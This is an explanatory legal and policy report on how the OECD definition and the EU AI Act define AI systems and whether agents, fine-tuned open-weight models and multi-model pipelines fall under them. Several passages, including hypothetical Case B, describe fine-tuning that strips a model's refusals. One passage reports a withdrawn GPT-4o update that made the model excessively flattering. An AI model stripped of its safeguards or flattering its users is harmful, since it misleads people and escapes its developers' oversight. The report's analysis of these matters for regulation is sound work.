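# How laws define AI systems, and whether the definitions cover agents assembled from models and tools

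## How an agent is assembled and how a legal definition decides what is regulated

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal through a sequence of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or sending email, with little human involvement between the steps. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process invoices and screen job applications. Most AI laws have no category for agents. They attach duties to an "AI system", a "general-purpose AI model", a "frontier model" or a "high-risk" use, and a law covers an agent only if the agent, or some part of it, fits one of that law's categories.

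The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) regards this omission as deliberate, since a definition tied to one technical design would need constant revision. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on the subject preliminary.

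An agent usually combines parts from several suppliers. One firm trains the model, another writes the software around it, and others run the services the agent uses. How those parts fit together determines which legal definition applies and to whom.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around an AI model, now usually a large language model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. The parameters, or weights, are numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. The architecture is the arrangement of those connections. Developers set the weights by training, which for a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

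A language model takes in text, produces more text, and then stops. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes the model as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next except what the caller puts back into its input. The paper therefore locates an agent's memory in the software around the model.

That software is the scaffold. It runs the model in a loop, gives it instructions and information, and carries out the actions the model's output calls for. Programmers write it in the ordinary way. Many engineers prefer the word "harness". *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses that word for all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use "harness" only for the part that runs the loop and "scaffold"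 for the software that connects the model to tools and memory. But according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), the two are hard to separate in a working agent because the harness keeps reassembling the scaffold's contents as it runs. The word "scaffold" can therefore cover both.

The scaffold manages several other parts:

- The system prompt is a text of standing instructions that goes to the model along with each request. It describes the agent's role and the limits on its behaviour.
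- Memory is stored text, such as notes or the results of earlier work, that the scaffold retrieves and inserts into the model's input.
- Tools are outside functions that the agent can call: a browser, a command line, a database, another model.
- Filters are checks that detect and block harmful material on its way into or out of the model.

A filter is separate software that whoever runs the agent can switch off, whereas a refusal comes from the model's weights, because the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, and removing it means altering the model. This difference matters a good deal for models that anyone can download.

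The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, distinguishes models such as GPT-5 from systems such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes in detail how the company's coding agent, Codex CLI, handles a small job. The agent runs on the user's own computer and reaches the model through a server. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

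1. The scaffold assembles the prompt. It gathers the standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and last of all the user's request.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the server, and the model generates a response. At this point the response is a request for a tool call: run the command that prints the README file.
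3. The scaffold runs the command on the user's computer.
4. The scaffold adds the model's request and the command's output to the end of the original prompt and sends the whole text back. The model now generates its next step with the contents of the file in its input.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user in place of a tool call. Here the message reports that the diagram is in the file, and control returns to the user.

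One request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. If the user replies, the scaffold sends the earlier messages and tool calls again with the new message at the end. Every model can handle only a limited amount of text in one call, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it grows too long.

The parts in this example come from different sources. The tool list Bolin prints contains a command-line tool built into Codex, a web search that the model's server provides, and a weather service that the user has added. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but does not sandbox tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Users can also replace the model, because a setting lets them send Codex's requests to any server that accepts the same format.

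Reid and colleagues define an agent by its loop and call a system without one a prompt or a workflow. They also caution against giving too much credit to the scaffold, the software around the model, because today's agents owe much of their competence to training by model developers. That training includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) describes the scaffold as controlling what the model sees, what it can do and how errors are detected. A rule would therefore have to cover both the model and the scaffold to address the source of much of an agent's skill and what the agent can access.

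### Fine-tuning, open weights and pipelines

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A developer first trains a model on a very large and varied body of data, which takes an enormous amount of computation. The developer, or anyone else with sufficient access, can then continue the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as radiological images. This produces new weights, but nearly all the computation behind them took place earlier, perhaps at another firm. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and other people use it to undo that teaching. In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse techniques meant to make models resist misuse.

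An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can monitor use, block a customer or withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Existing copies stay in circulation. Casper and colleagues add that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer testing an open-weight model before release has to assess the range of modified versions that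 others might make from it.

A multi-model pipeline links several models so that the output of one becomes the input of another. One model might read a scanned form, another summarise it and another check the summary. The order may be fixed, or the scaffold may choose which model acts at each step. If the scaffold does this in a loop, the pipeline is also an agent. Each model is trained separately, possibly by a different developer, so the pipeline has no figure for training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) unless someone decides how to add up the figures for its models.

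### From a definition to a duty

Whether an AI statute applies, and what it requires, depends on a series of conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* (2025) presents these conditions as a flowchart of questions for companies working out their position under the Act. Some answers lead to another question, some to a duty, and some to a box marked "Out of scope" or "Excluded", where the inquiry may end. Guides to the Act order the questions differently, but the main ones are what kind of object the thing is, what it is for or how large it is, who made it, and whether it has reached the market.

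Most accounts start with the kind of object being regulated. The Act places duties on AI systems and on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. Its definition of an AI system derives from the wording used by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software that meets neither definition is not covered. Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent built on another company's model involves both a system and a model, and a different firm may be responsible for each. The two therefore have to be assessed separately, since the model may be covered even if the system is not.

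Courts outside the EU have also had to distinguish a model from the application built on it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues recount, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components of their application had led the model to produce the material.

The next condition for AI systems concerns their use. The Act's main safety duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their role in a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Others are high-risk because their provider intends them for one of eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A few other kinds of system, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties. The rest carry no requirements, and the European Commission's *Frequently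 Asked Questions* cites an estimate, made while the Commission was preparing the law, that these would make up 85% of AI systems.

The Act also uses size to classify general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. Such models are classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also place a model in this class on other grounds, including its number of users, its access to tools and its results on capability tests. Some US state laws cover systems that play a part in a "consequential decision" about a job, a home, credit or health care, and more recent ones cover firms that have trained a "frontier model" above a compute threshold.

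When the law covers a system, someone must still be responsible for complying. *Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or model (or has it developed) and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. One firm can hold several roles, and the Future of Life Institute tells such a firm to go through its questions once for each role. A company can also become the provider of someone else's high-risk system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it.

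Many duties also depend on release. They begin when a provider places a system or model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there commercially, whether for payment or free of charge. For systems, they can also begin with "putting into service", which covers a first supply directly to a deployer or for the provider's own use. Research, testing and development before that point fall outside the rules, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. A system can therefore come under the Act without any change to its weights or code.

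The duties also take effect on different dates. Those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and those on transparency since August 2026. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to August 2028 for regulated products.

Under the Act, how dangerous a system is matters only as far as one of the conditions captures it, through a listed use, a count of operations or a decision by the Commission. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among known roles. They find these assumptions workable for many conventional products but unreliable for agents.

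### Three example systems

Three imaginary systems, made up for illustration, give the tests something definite to work on. Their facts stay fixed throughout.

Case A is an agent that a two-person firm sells for general office and coding work. The founders write a scaffold with browser and command-line tools around a leading closed model, which they access over the internet. They train nothing. The model's developer holds the weights, while the founders control the instructions and the choice of tools. Products of this general type are common, and Nannini and colleagues list coding agents that write code, run tests and deploy the result among the main kinds now in use.

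In Case B, a developer trains an open-weight model using 3×10^25 operations. A firm downloads the weights and fine-tunes them with a further 10^22 operations, one three-thousandth of the original amount. The fine-tuning stops the model from refusing harmful requests.

Case C is a recruitment pipeline that links four models to rank job applicants. Training each model took 4×10^24 operations, which is less than half of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Training all four took 1.6×10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

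## The OECD definition of an AI system in 2019 and 2023

Most legal definitions of an AI system go back to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard on AI, which ministers adopted in May 2019. It sets out principles for trustworthy AI and defines an AI system for the purpose of those principles. The OECD rewrote the definition in November 2023 and revised the principles in May 2024. The 2023 definition is still current. According to the OECD, the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use it.

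### The wording, clause by clause

Both versions start from "a machine-based system". After that, nearly every clause differs.

| Clause | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" |
| Operation | "can … make" outputs | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" |
| Outputs | "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" |
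| Environment | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" |
| Variation | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" |

The new wording on objectives matters most for agents. In a post explaining the update, the OECD cited a scientific consensus that a system's objectives may be implicit as well as explicit. An objective is explicit if a developer programs it directly. The OECD's first example of an implicit objective is a self-driving car that follows traffic rules, which has the objective of protecting lives although nobody programmed it as such. Its other example is ChatGPT, which acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly from human feedback.

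The OECD (2024) gave a fuller account in an explanatory memorandum the following March. *What is AI?*, an OECD post on the memorandum's main points, sorts an AI system's objectives into four overlapping categories. Some objectives are explicit and defined by people, as in a game-playing program. Some are implicit in rules, and some are implicit in training data, in which case the engineers may not know what the objectives are. Others are not fully known in advance, because the system learns about them from its users.

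If a user tells an agent to fix a bug, the agent may decide to install a missing package and rewrite a test, which are objectives the user did not set. The 2023 wording rules out an argument that a developer could have made under the 2019 wording, that the definition covered only the pursuit of objectives set by a human. That argument would probably have failed anyway, because the sub-goals served a task that came from a person. In the memorandum, the OECD maintains that the objectives of an AI system always lead back to a human who started its development. It adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems, as an agent does when it delegates part of its job to another agent. An agent that pursues a sub-goal nobody asked for therefore still meets the definition, though the sub-goal brings no extra scrutiny.

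The OECD added "infers" to stress the role of input, which may come from humans or machines. According to the memorandum, a system infers how to generate an output when it takes input from its environment and processes it through one or more models, as when an image classifier turns pixels into a label. The memorandum also applies "infers" to building a system, when training produces a model from data. This account suits agents well, because after the first step most of the input to an agent's model is tool results, which come from machines. But "infers" does little to separate AI from ordinary software. The OECD concedes that the line between them is not clear, and it counts as AI both systems that apply hand-written rules and systems that learn from data.

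The OECD added "content" to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative systems, which produce text, images or video. It regards content as technically a subset of predictions, recommendations and decisions, so in its view the 2019 version already covered these systems. It changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international texts and partly because "real or virtual" implied that virtual environments are not real. The OECD considers them real in the sense that they accept real actions from a system and send real input back. The environment of an agent that deletes files or sends email clearly fits this description.

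The OECD also made a smaller edit to the same clause, which its list of reasons does not mention. It changed outputs "influencing" an environment in the 2019 text to outputs that "can influence" one in the 2023 text. The newer wording arguably covers a model's request for a tool call even if the scaffold blocks it.

The OECD added "adaptiveness" because some systems keep changing after release, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to its user's voice. According to the memorandum, this matters to regulators because later adaptation may invalidate safety assurances that were sound at release. An assessor would therefore have to vouch for every future version of the system under all possible data. Automated testing during adaptation only partly eases this problem.

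The OECD associates adaptiveness mainly with machine-learning systems whose models continue to evolve. It is unclear whether an agent counts as adaptive if its weights stay the same but its behaviour changes because the scaffold has stored new notes or a user has connected new tools. The answer does not affect whether the definition covers the agent, because the clause on autonomy and adaptiveness describes how AI systems differ and sets no minimum level of either.

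The OECD also dropped the phrase "operate with varying levels" because readers might take it to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The OECD did not intend that meaning, but an agent's autonomy often does change. The OECD (2022) had already distinguished four levels of autonomy in its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*. At the lowest level, a system only advises. Above that, it acts if a human agrees, then acts unless a human vetoes, and finally acts with no human involvement. A user can raise a coding agent's level of autonomy by telling it to stop asking permission before each command.

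### From intelligent agents to AI systems

The structure of the definition comes from the 2019 expert group, whose work the OECD published as *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*. Sun and colleagues quote its main passages. The group divided an AI system into sensors, operational logic and actuators. Sensors collect data from the environment. The operational logic uses the data and a set of objectives to produce a recommendation, prediction or decision. Actuators act on that output to change the environment. The core of the system is a model, which the group defined as an "actionable representation" of all or part of the environment.

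The group adapted this picture from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig explain AI in terms of intelligent agents, which perceive an environment and act on it. Sun and colleagues find that the expert group's "AI system" is almost identical to the textbook's "intelligent agent". The group also used the two terms as alternatives. The system's operational logic corresponds to what Russell and Norvig call the agent function, a mathematical mapping from the sequence of an agent's perceptions to an action.

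Russell and Norvig distinguish that abstract function from the agent program, the software that implements it on a physical machine. They write:

Agent = architecture + program

The architecture consists of the sensors, the actuators and a computing device. The OECD group did not maintain this distinction. Sun and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. On the group's account, the car consists of a radar, an engine and a logical mapping between them, which omits the computer.

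A present-day agent fits the 2019 picture quite well. Its perceptions are prompts and tool results, the language model selects the next step, and the scaffold carries it out through tools. The main mismatch is that the language model itself chooses the action. For Russell and Norvig, a model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action, and another part of the program chooses which action to take.

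The expert group also allowed sensors and actuators to be human. Sun and colleagues use a credit-scoring program to illustrate the difficulty. On a strict reading, the program alone is not an AI system because it has no actuator. If the bank employee who approves or refuses the loan counts as the actuator, the program qualifies, but the system then includes a person.

Although the definition descends from a theory of agents, neither version has a rule for deciding when an agent's linked components count as a single system, or where one system ends and another begins. In its 2022 framework, the OECD observed that the vast majority of AI systems in real use are composites, which combine linked models from different sources. Its example is Google Photos, where a search by date runs on rules that people wrote, while a search for "flowers" uses an AI model to recognise what is in the pictures.

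The framework describes composite AI as "an interlinked network of agents". The OECD warned that such networks have unpredictable boundaries and effects, and that a single developer can plan and test a hybrid system but not a network of AIs. It added that combining models often improves accuracy, but that errors can spread and multiply, especially when later models do not account for the uncertainty in earlier results. One of the framework's criteria is whether a system contains one model or several, though the OECD notes that objective and consistent information on this may be hard to find. When the OECD revised the definition a year later, it added nothing about composite AI.

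### How "model" changed its meaning

The OECD's explanation of "infers" relies on the word "model", which it has used in several ways. Sun and colleagues traced the changes in their survey. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards on definitions or taxonomies of AI models and systems. Removing duplicates and papers on particular applications left 896, of which they analysed 37. They also searched more than 80 policy documents by hand, including key texts from the EU, the United States and China published up to October 2025.

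The review, which included 37 papers, found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of models. Many of the definitions from major organisations can be traced to the OECD or to Russell and Norvig. The sample of papers is fairly small, but the findings about the OECD do not depend on it, because they come from a close reading of the OECD's own texts.

In 2019 the expert group treated a model as a representation of the environment and the operational logic as the part that produces outputs. The 2022 framework introduced "AI model" as a separate term. Its text still calls a model a representation, but its diagram puts the AI model where the operational logic had been. The text also says that models interact with environments, but Sun and colleagues object that only a system can do this. In a game-playing program, for example, the model generates probabilities for the possible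 moves, and the surrounding software makes the move.

The framework's text separates the model from the algorithms that use it to generate outputs more carefully than its diagram does. By the 2024 memorandum, however, the OECD defined a model mainly by its role in producing outputs. Sun and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in technology rather than to deliberate refinement. Some systems learn which actions earn rewards without building a representation of their environment, so they contain no "model" in the 2019 sense. The OECD widened the term to include them.

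Sun and colleagues identify five senses of "model" in the memorandum:

- a core component that an AI system uses to infer outputs from inputs
- a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something, following a definition from the standards body ISO
- an input-output function, such as a decision tree or neural network
- a world model, which represents how the environment changes and lets the system compare the consequences of possible actions
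- a policy or Q-function, which selects an action or estimates how good each action would be

The listed senses overlap. The OECD treats a policy as a kind of input-output function, and a neural network can be both a function and a component. There is a sharper conflict between two of the senses, a representation that informs a choice and a function that makes the choice.

For agents, it is also unclear whether the function connects the inputs and outputs of the model or those of the whole system. In the 2022 diagram, the system's inputs go directly into the AI model and the system's outputs come directly from it, so there is no place for a scaffold on either side of the model.

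### What binding laws inherit

Such looseness does little harm in the OECD Recommendation, for which the definition was written. A Recommendation is not legally binding. The OECD describes it as a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to implement. Its principles address "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in a system's lifecycle, and hold them accountable "based on their roles". The OECD states in the memorandum that the definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", which it leaves to each jurisdiction. It also cautions that governments may need further criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context.

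Legislators have nevertheless copied the wording into binding law. The EU's AI Act follows the 2023 version closely, and some US state laws also borrow from it. The OECD encouraged this, since one of its aims in 2023 was to align its definition with work under way in the EU and Japan. A shared definition makes one country's rules easier to reconcile with another's. But Sun and colleagues argue that a taxonomy designed to assign no duties causes problems in a law that has to assign them.

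The boundary between model and system is the clearest example. A law could place one set of duties on whoever makes a model and another on whoever makes a system. The two founders in Case A wrote a scaffold around another company's model. If a model is a component, they have made only a system. But if a model is the function that turns a system's inputs into its outputs, they changed that function when they wrote the system prompt, and they might owe a model maker's duties even though they have never held the weights. The memorandum's five senses do not rule out either answer, so the law or its regulator has to define the boundary.

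The definition is also difficult to use in statutes because it is so broad. The OECD intends it to include systems "ranging from simple to complex", which is reasonable for principles that people apply according to their role. But a statute with audits and fines can hardly treat all those systems alike, so legislators add further conditions, such as listed uses or compute thresholds, to determine which systems are subject to duties.

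### The three cases under both versions

Both versions cover the agent in Case A. The customer's request supplies the human-defined objective that the 2019 text requires, and the agent's decisions about what to click or run influence virtual environments. The code it writes is "content" under the 2023 text, and the OECD's view is that the 2019 text covered it too. The founders and the model's developer are both AI actors. Neither version settles whether the developer's model, which runs on a server with its own interface, is a second AI system inside the founders' product.

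In Case B, the firm fine-tunes an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. A file of weights receives no input and generates no output by itself, so it is hard to call the file an AI system under either version. Both versions apply once someone runs the weights with software that feeds in prompts and returns answers. The fine-tuning does not change this, because no clause in either version refers to safeguards, danger or training compute.

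The OECD's 2019 description of an AI system's lifecycle mentioned only "model building", whereas the current one includes adapting existing models to specific tasks. This makes it easier to classify a firm that fine-tunes a model as an AI actor. The 2024 revision also calls for safeguards against intentional misuse, and for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. The original developer cannot do any of these three things to copies that others have downloaded.

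The 2022 framework suggests that when others can retrain a model, many risk-management responsibilities would probably shift to whoever retrains it. In Case B, that would be the firm that removed the refusals. But the framework is a tool for describing AI systems, and nobody can enforce it against the firm.

The recruitment pipeline in Case C also meets both versions. It produces a ranking, which is a recommendation, for a purpose that people have set. If a recruiter uses the ranking to decide whom to interview, the recruiter is a human actuator in the expert group's description. The pipeline could count as one system, four, or five (the four models plus the pipeline as a whole). The memorandum describes an AI system as typically combining "one or more" models, which supports counting the pipeline as one system. But each model could meet the definition separately if it has software to receive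 input and return output.

Whether an agent counts as one AI system or several makes little difference under the OECD's principles, because everyone involved is an AI actor either way. The number matters under a statute that requires an assessment or a registration for each system.

### The OECD's work on agents in 2025 and 2026

The OECD has begun to study agents without changing its definition. The agenda for an expert meeting in March 2025 included a "deep dive" on agentic AI (OECD, 2025). A draft report on definitions followed in November, according to *Agentic AI Project*, a page from the Japanese research institute NICT. The project also includes a paper on use cases.

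The OECD working paper *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects the features that existing definitions of agents mention most often and maps them to the elements of the 2023 definition of an AI system. The OECD thus treats agents as a kind of AI system rather than a separate category.

*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post about the paper, distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. An "AI agent" perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, and uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to a system of several co-ordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for longer, with minimal human supervision. Case A is an AI agent under these definitions. Case C is probably neither, unless its models choose their own steps towards a goal.

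The description of agentic AI treats a group of co-ordinated agents as one system, which makes it closer to a rule for composites than anything in the 2019 or 2023 definition. But the OECD presents it as an account of how people use the term. The post does not define how much co-ordination makes several agents one system, or assign responsibility when the agents come from different firms.

The OECD's paper has not settled the definition of an agent. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority's innovation lab, found in August that no definition was universally accepted, and counted around ten competing ones in the OECD's paper. The OECD describes the paper as a foundation for further analysis and suggests that later typologies could sort agents by autonomy, adaptiveness, field of use and scale of impact.

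## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act turned most of the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system into binding law, and has applied since February 2025. Except for separate rules on general-purpose models, the Act's bans and duties apply only to software that meets this definition. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to 7% of its annual worldwide turnover, according to Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog.

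EU legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change Article 3(1). The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, revises the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions of company size.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) contains the most detailed official reading of Article 3(1). The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission declines to list exhaustively which systems meet the definition and wants each system's architecture and functions assessed separately.

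### The seven elements

The Commission divides the definition in Article 3(1) into seven elements. Six are required and one, adaptiveness, is optional. An element counts even if it is present only while developers are building the system, or only once the system is in use.

The first requirement, that the system be "machine-based", excludes almost nothing. The Commission counts quantum computers, and even biological systems if they can compute.

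The Act departs most clearly from the OECD's definition on autonomy. The OECD's 2023 text mentions autonomy only as something that varies between AI systems. The Act makes it a condition, using the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which is close to the 2019 wording that the OECD had dropped as ambiguous. The condition is easy to meet because the Commission excludes only systems designed to work entirely under manual control. A program meets it even if a person types in the input, as long as the program produces the output by itself. The law firm Linklaters objects in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"* that most computer programs run automatically once written, and gives the example of Microsoft Word, which needs no continuing help from Microsoft.

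Adaptiveness is optional because the Act says only that a system "may" exhibit it. The Act's drafters meant self-learning, in which a system's behaviour changes while it is in use. Nannini and colleagues think this describes an agent that accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. The OECD's text leaves unclear whether such an agent counts as adaptive.

A system must also have objectives, explicit or implicit, as in the OECD text. The Commission distinguishes these from the system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider has in mind. A company's virtual assistant might have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work. The sub-goals an agent sets for itself are objectives in this sense, but they do not change the intended purpose, which determines whether the agent is high-risk.

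The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the words "such as" leave the list open. In the Commission's recruitment example, a suggestion of whom to hire is a recommendation if people evaluate it, but a decision if the system applies it automatically. By the same reasoning, a coding agent makes recommendations if it asks permission before each command, and decisions if the user lets it run commands without asking.

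Finally, the outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The Commission counts data flows and software ecosystems as virtual environments. Linklaters finds it unclear what this condition adds to the requirement that the system produce outputs. An agent that edits files or sends email meets the condition under any interpretation.

That leaves inference, which has to do most of the work of separating AI from other software.

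### Inference and rules written by people

The Act's recitals are numbered explanations that precede its articles and help courts interpret them. *Recital 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, calls the capability to infer a key characteristic of AI systems. It also excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The OECD counts some systems that apply hand-written rules as AI, so the EU definition is narrower than the OECD's, although the two share most of their wording.

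Engineers usually use "inference" to mean running a trained model. The recital uses the word for both obtaining outputs and deriving models or algorithms from inputs or data. The Commission places the first mainly in the use phase and the second mainly in the building phase. It interprets the Act's phrase "infers … how to generate outputs" as referring to the building phase. On this reading, whether software "infers" depends mainly on how it acquired its method of turning inputs into outputs.

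*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) gives the example of a program that decides asylum cases. If the program applies rules that people defined, the Act does not cover it, because the program does not infer how to decide. The Act would cover a program that had learned from past rulings, even though both programs might refuse the same asylum seeker.

The recital names two kinds of techniques that enable inference. One is machine learning, and the Commission's examples include a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled. The other is "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply doctors' encoded knowledge to a patient's symptoms.

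Data Protection Report sees a contradiction in the recital because people also write the rules of an expert system. One way to reconcile the two passages is to distinguish ordinary programs, which carry out each rule as an instruction, from expert systems, which combine rules and facts to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that case. The guidelines partly support this reading by describing expert systems as reasoning through "deductive or inductive engines", but they do not specify how much combining is enough.

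### Software that the Commission excludes

The Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even if they infer "in a narrow manner":

- Aids to mathematical optimisation make established calculations faster. An example is a machine-learning model that approximates turbulence or the behaviour of clouds within a physics-based weather forecast.
- Basic data processing follows fixed instructions. An example is a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month.
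- Classical heuristics are problem-solving methods that find approximate solutions without learning from data. The Commission's example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method of looking ahead through possible moves on the assumption that the opponent will make the best replies.
- Simple prediction systems perform no better than a basic statistical rule. An example is a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's.

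Data Protection Report found no obvious logic in the Commission's examples. It was reviewing an earlier draft, but the passages it quoted are also in the final text, and the criticism is justified. The Commission excludes the chess program, yet lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that enable inference. It counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

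The criterion for exclusion also changes from group to group. The Commission excludes basic data processing because of its technique and simple prediction because of its performance. For optimisation aids, it treats long use of a method as a sign that the method is basic. Linklaters objects that the weather example seems to depend on the software's purpose rather than on how it works, and that many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

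The exclusion for optimisation aids may have the most money at stake, because the Commission mentions logistic regression there. Many lenders use logistic regression for credit scoring, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. It is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. It multiplies each fact about the borrower by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). People choose the formula and use data to determine the weights.

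The Commission excludes such models on the grounds that they can infer but do not go beyond "basic data processing". Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, point out that this conflicts with recital 12, under which the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. They add that developers build most machine-learning models by optimisation, since training means adjusting a model to minimise its errors. The exclusion also describes models used to speed up an optimisation method, which is not why a lender uses logistic regression. It is therefore unclear whether the exclusion covers credit scores.

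Poretschkin and Naeven propose grading systems by how far data shape the route from input to output:

- Level 0: people fix the whole route in advance.
- Level 1: people fix the formula and data set its numbers, as in plain logistic regression.
- Level 2: data select among options that people have defined, such as which variables to include.
- Level 3: data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
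- Level 4: data also determine how the system represents its inputs, as in a large language model.

They conclude that Level 0 is outside the Act's definition and that Levels 3 and 4 fit it closely. The guidelines do not make clear whether Levels 1 and 2 meet the definition. The scheme deals only with systems that learn from data, so it does not help with expert systems.

To try it out, Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. For one, an algorithm grouped borrowers into bands, such as income ranges, and chose which variables to use, which put it at Level 3. For the other, people made those choices by hand and only the weights came from the data, which put it at Level 1.

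The two scorecards performed almost equally well on test data. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard ranked the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the manual scorecard did so 85.0% of the time. The automated scorecard had a slightly larger lead in average precision (0.374 against 0.360), a measure better suited to rare events such as defaults. If Level 1 is outside the definition, a lender could avoid the Act's high-risk duties by having its staff choose the bands and variables, while losing little accuracy.

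Linklaters doubts that the grey area matters much in practice, because the Act's heavily regulated uses often need technology that is plainly AI. Credit scoring is an exception, since it is heavily regulated but doesn't always need such technology. The argument is stronger for today's agents, because the large language models they use are at the top of Poretschkin and Naeven's scale.

### Case A with and without its model

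The founders in Case A wrote only the scaffold, so the test gives different results for their whole product and for their own code.

| Element | Scaffold with the model | Scaffold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes: it takes many steps without approval | Probably: the loop runs without manual control |
| Adaptiveness (optional) | Arguably, if it stores notes | Arguably, if it stores notes |
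| Objectives | Yes: the user's task and the sub-goals the agent sets | Yes, in a thin sense: to run the loop the founders programmed |
| Inference | Yes: training produced the model from data | No: it follows rules that the founders wrote |
| Outputs | Yes: code, text and decisions about what to do next | Few of its own: it mainly passes on prompts and results |
| Influence on an environment | Yes: it changes files and uses websites | Yes, if something gives it a command to run |

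The product as a whole meets the Act's definition of an AI system, but the scaffold alone does not. The definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, whereas the scaffold's code specifies when to call the model, how to run a command and when to stop.

Poretschkin and Naeven classify a whole system by the component with the highest level of inference, which would put the founders' agent at Level 4 even though most of the product is ordinary code. Their rule does not appear in the Act, but some rule of this kind seems necessary because every AI system contains a good deal of conventional software. It also makes no difference that the model runs on someone else's server, because under Recital 12, AI can serve a product's functions without being physically part of it.

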